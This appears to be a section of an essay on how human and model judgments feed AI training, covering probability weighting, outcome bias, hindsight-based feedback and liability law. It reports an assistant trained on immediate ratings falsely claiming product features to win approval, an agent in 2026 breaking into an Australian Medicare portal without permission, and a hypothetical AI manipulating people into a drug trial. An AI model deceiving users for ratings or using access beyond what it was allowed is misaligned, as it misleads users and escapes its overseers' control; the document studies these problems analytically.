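Lottery-level comparisons work only if people understand the probabilities. Psychologists have found that people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, describe this with a formula in which someone treats a probability p as if it were

w(p) = exp(−β × (−ln p)^α)

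If α and β are both 1, the person gives a probability p a weight of exactly p. If α is 0.65 and β is still 1, a 1% risk counts as about 6.7% and a 5% risk as about 13%.

Suppose a judge thinks that harming the bystander is worth −9 and helping the user is worth +1. The judge should accept risks of harm of up to 10%, but a 2.7% risk already feels like 10%, so the judge rejects anything above 2.7%. A developer who takes these answers at face value will conclude that the harm is worth about −36, four times the value the judge gives it.

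The developer could correct for the distortion by asking about several probabilities and estimating α and β as well. But on Buchak's theory, extra weight on a bad outcome can be reasonable caution rather than a distortion, and correcting for it would then remove part of what the judge values. It would help to check whether judges stand by their answers after seeing the risk explained another way.

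The wording of the question also matters. Knox and colleagues suspect that people's training and the way they give their answers affect whether they judge how good a decision was or how desirable its result was. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports tests of different questions about a simulated vehicle whose movements were partly random. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to the reward along a path and to where the vehicle ended up. Changing the question also moved people's answers towards a model based on the quality of decisions, which the researchers hadn't intended. So a developer can't assume that people are comparing lotteries just because the task involves chance.

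### How language models value lotteries

Developers sometimes use language models to stand in for people, as Aouad and colleagues did in their simulations, so it matters whether the models value a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* by giving 23 models many choices between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes. They inferred the size of each preference from how consistently a model chose, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does, and then asked the models about lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing.

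The more capable the model, the closer its utility for a lottery came to the average utility of the possible outcomes. The same was true when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, its utility for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average for the individual candidates.

This is some of the best support for the view that choice noise reveals strength of preference. The scores came from choices between outcomes, and in the more capable models they predicted the value of lotteries fairly well. But the result concerns language models, whose inconsistencies may have different causes from people's. It also doesn't show whether the models value fair chances, since the lotteries don't divide anything between people. If a model valued every lottery over "Ann treated" and "Bob treated" at the probability-weighted average of their values, it could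 never prefer the coin toss to both outcomes.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the first step with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices between outcomes. But as the title suggests, the preferences that models state in such tests may not carry over to their behavior.

Tak and colleagues found that models follow the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms more closely when they reason before answering. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, took stated probabilities almost at face value and usually chose the option with the higher expected payout. It might therefore misread fewer probabilities than a human judge would. But it valued money almost linearly, so it wouldn't represent people who dislike financial risk. When prompted to show fear, it almost never gambled.

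*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes making models even more consistent by measuring how far their choices depart from any that a coherent objective could produce, and penalizing that gap in training. The method needs no human labels because it only checks a model's answers against one another. Andrews stresses that a model could pass every consistency test and still have terrible goals.

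A penalty of this kind could also remove a preference that some people would want to keep. If a developer tested for expected utility using choices about Ann and Bob, and described each outcome only by who gets the drug, the test would count it as an error to prefer a coin toss over giving the drug directly to either patient. Training would then push the model towards indifference.

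## Judging a choice by what happened to follow

People who compare lotteries or imagined outcomes judge them before anyone has acted. Much other feedback comes afterwards, from someone who sees the one result that occurred. Unlike ex post evaluation, a hindsight judgment depends on that one result, so luck can decide whether a choice is rated well.

### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had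 the same information in both versions.

The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still gave higher marks to decisions that had turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

Even the result of an option the person didn't choose can affect the rating. In another of the experiments, 40 people judged a man who could take a sure $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They gave the sure $200 a rating of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

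Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed the bias. But participants on the whole thought that outcomes should count, with an average answer above 4 on a five-point scale whichever version they had seen. A developer therefore can't assume that people who rate results would want the influence of luck removed.

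Outcomes can be useful evidence. If we don't know what a physician knew, a patient's death is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Outcomes also help us estimate unknown probabilities. As Baron and Hershey explain, we can learn how many red cards an unfamiliar deck contains by drawing from it, but drawing adds nothing if we already know the deck is standard. Neither reason applies to the bypass case, because the students knew the odds.

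### A reckless act with good marks

Suppose an AI system can carry out a request in two ways. The reckless way helps the user 99% of the time and seriously harms a bystander 1% of the time. The careful way never harms anyone, but it helps the user only 80% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. If we assign invented values of 1 to helping the user, 0 to achieving nothing and −100 to the harm, the two ways compare as follows.

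| Method | Cases that earn a good mark | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 99 in 100 | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 |
| Careful | 80 in 100 | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 |

The reckless method is slightly worse than doing nothing, yet a judge who sees one result will nearly always approve of it. Comparing results in pairs doesn't help. If we draw one result from each method at random, the reckless one is better in 19.8% of pairs, the careful one in 1%, and the rest are ties.

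Averaging over many cases can correct this, as long as we score each result at its full value instead of just marking it good or bad. In 10,000 uses of the reckless method, we would expect about 9,900 successes and 100 harms, for an average value of −0.01. Reinforcement learning depends on the same principle. Each attempt earns a realized reward, and the average over many attempts approaches the expected reward.

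A small sample can easily miss the harm. There is a 37% chance that 100 uses of the reckless method will include no harm, which would give it a perfect average of 1. A developer needs 299 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

Someone also has to notice and record each harm. If the developer hears about only one harm in ten and counts the others as successes, the reckless method appears to be worth 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, and looks better than the careful one. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

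Even a complete record of results can leave out the chances people had, which an ex ante evaluation depends on. Real patients go through the coin toss for the drug only once, so we can't work out their chances from their results alone.

### When judges' forecasts are wrong

Asking for ratings before the results are known avoids hindsight's vulnerability to luck, but judges then have to predict the results, and the system they are judging can influence their predictions.

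In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a shopping assistant. A customer wants a product that meets some requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary feedback training, the judge rates the conversation as soon as it ends. An assistant can earn a high rating by falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution, because the judge doesn't yet know the claim is false.

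Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating:

1. The customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy something.
2. A second model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television meets the requirement.
3. The judge sees this result and then rates the assistant.

The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by making the future sound better than it is. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

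During training, a larger language model played both the customer and the judge. Ordinary training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers more satisfied but lowered the true value of their purchases. Then 200 people each used one of two versions of the same model. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then keep or return the product.

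| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the conversation, so their immediate ratings didn't reveal that one was misleading them.

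Luck played little part in this experiment, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. A judge who saw one simulated result of the reckless method would still miss the harm 99 times in 100. Liang and colleagues' mathematics avoids this problem by averaging over repeated simulations, but this works only if the developer runs enough of them and the simulator produces the harm about as often as it really occurs. The developer could instead tell the judge about the 1% risk, which would make this a lottery-level comparison.

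### Judging the past or predicting the future

Judges may also make predictions without being asked. Developers who train robots and game-playing systems often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) ask in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* whether people judge only what happens in each clip or also what they expect to happen next. A chess player may prefer the clip in which a queen is captured only because they expect the capture to help win the game.

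Marklund and Van Roy propose that people score a clip by adding the two parts together:

score = total reward during the clip + V(situation at the end)

V is the reward the person expects from then on, and this expectation may be wrong. In the main example, a robot should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the treasure is five steps to the right. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps to the right.

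| What the person takes into account | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the steps shown | −1 | −2 | A |
| Also the way back from a dead end on the left | −1 − 6 = −7 | −2 − 3 = −5 | B |
| Also a shortcut, two steps further left | −1 − 2 = −3 | −2 − 3 = −5 | A |

A developer who misreads these choices will train the system towards the wrong goal. If the software is built on the assumption that people judge only the steps shown, it will treat a preference for B as evidence that the person likes the squares on the right. Knox and colleagues had proposed another model, in which people judge how good each action was compared with the best one available. Marklund and Van Roy point out that this model works only if the person's beliefs are correct. If the person wrongly believes there is a shortcut, software with an accurate map will infer that the person values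 going left for its own sake.

Estimating the rewards and V separately avoids both mistakes. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the estimated rewards match the person's goals even if V is wrong, under two conditions. The person must rank complete futures, including lotteries over them, by expected total reward. The person must also prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the lottery of futures they imagine following the first clip to the one they imagine following the second. So a person comparing two clips may be comparing lotteries whose probabilities they have only imagined.

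The theorem also assumes that people expect the effects of what happens in a clip to fade eventually. That is reasonable when a robot can turn round and walk back, but not when somebody in the clip dies. The proof therefore doesn't cover the harms that matter most when a system imposes risks on people.

### What the system could have foreseen

Liang and colleagues improve feedback by showing judges more of what happened. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) object to training that uses only what happened and ignores what the system expected when it acted, which they call the "hindsight trap". Such training rewards a correct guess as much as a correct answer the system knew, and it penalizes a mistake the system could have anticipated no more than one it couldn't.

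The model predicts whether each of its attempts will succeed before it learns the result. Training then gives extra weight to the attempts whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

| The model's prediction | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Normal weight | Double weight |
| Failure | Double weight | Normal weight |

A third possible answer, "uncertain", falls outside this table. Double weight was the default, but Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller and larger increases.

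On science questions, the default version reduced overconfidence. By the end of training, 23.9% of the attempts that the model predicted would succeed failed, compared with 34.2% under the original training method. Average accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 64.0%. Giving extra weight to attempts at random raised accuracy to 65.4%, but 33.3% of predicted successes still failed. The predictions therefore seem to have made the model less overconfident rather than better at answering. The advantage over random weighting was smaller on tasks that used software tools, where 33.6% of predicted successes failed under the default version and 36.3% under random weighting.

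The method is less suited to the reckless act because a prediction of success is correct 99% of the time. Those attempts get normal weight, and the model has no way to report a 1% risk. The method can even reward luck, since training reinforces an action twice as strongly when the system predicted failure but the action succeeded. That makes sense for a science question, where the model's prediction may understate its ability, but it would be dangerous for an action that succeeded by chance.

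The method also doesn't penalize a system more for going ahead when it expected to cause harm. It gives a foreseen failure normal weight and an unforeseen one double weight. Someone assessing blame would usually do the opposite, since knowingly taking a serious risk is worse than misjudging it. Zhang and colleagues aim to make the system's expectations more accurate, not to judge whether it should have acted on them.

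### Two questions a court can ask

When one person's activity injures another, the law has two main ways to decide who pays. Under negligence law, the person who caused the injury must pay only if they failed to take reasonable care beforehand, while under strict liability they must pay however careful they were. Weil's 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. People who do these things must pay for the resulting injuries even if they took every reasonable precaution, because the law treats the activities as abnormally dangerous.

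In a negligence case, the court is supposed to judge the decision rather than its result. But the court hears the case only because something went wrong, and outcome bias makes a reasonable decision look careless when the result is bad. Baron and Hershey mention malpractice suits as one place where this bias matters.

Weil argues that the negligence standard is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, an AI developer that runs the standard safety tests would probably avoid liability, even if those tests are known to be inadequate and the responsible choice was not to release the system. Weil therefore wants courts to treat developing the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity.

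Strict liability applies after an injury, but it affects choices that developers make in advance. Suppose each use of a system has a 1% chance of causing an injury that costs $1 million. A developer who must pay for every injury expects to pay $10,000 per use, so it is worth spending up to $5,000 per use on a precaution that halves the risk. Under negligence, a developer who already meets the accepted standard expects to pay nothing and has no financial reason to do more. Strict liability thus makes the developer consider expected harm without requiring the court to estimate it. It determines who pays without determining who deserves blame, and victims may have a claim to compensation whether or not the developer was at fault.

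This reasoning fails when the harm is larger than the developer can pay for. Suppose a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and the developer and its insurers can pay only $5 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, but their expected payment is only $5 million. If the catastrophe destroys the legal system, they will pay nothing.

Weil's solution is to add punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where a system causes a small harm in a way that reveals a risk of a much larger one. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for the risk it took of causing an uninsurable disaster. The court would then judge the choice partly by what could have happened.

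The proposal depends on how often such warnings occur. If there are 1,000 near misses for every $50 billion catastrophe, courts can cover the whole loss by charging the company an extra $50 million for each near miss. If there are only 10, the extra charge rises to $5 billion each, which is everything the company and its insurers can pay. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then probably be too weak to prevent the most extreme risks, and that the government might need to approve systems before their release. Courts would also have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that hasn't happened, a difficult forecast that strict liability otherwise leaves to the developer.

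### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", but said that its direct implications were minor and that similar incidents elsewhere might be more serious. These statements are consistent because the first is about what the agent did and how OpenAI handled it, while the second is about the damage that happened to follow. Someone who judged the breach only by its damage would consider it minor, although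 an agent that enters systems without permission could do much worse next time.

The case also shows how slowly a harm can enter the record. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the breach internally, after reviewing "billions" of past runs |
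| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

Anyone who calculated the average harm of OpenAI's agents in July would probably have counted this run as harmless. The effects of the breach remained uncertain even after the government knew about it. In September, Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

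Paying for the damage alone would give OpenAI little reason to change, since the direct damage was minor. Weil's punitive damages might apply if the breach caused an injury that a court could compensate and revealed a much larger risk. A court deciding negligence would consider OpenAI's precautions, including the fact that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologized for the breach and its slow response, but that it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

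The government has accepted a recommendation to consider changing the criminal law. One suggestion is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its AI model behaved harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Because the offence requires both harmful conduct and a lack of care, a careless company whose models had so far behaved harmlessly would not commit it. The planned AI regulator could still penalize that company for breaching mandatory safety obligations or refusing independent checks of its models.
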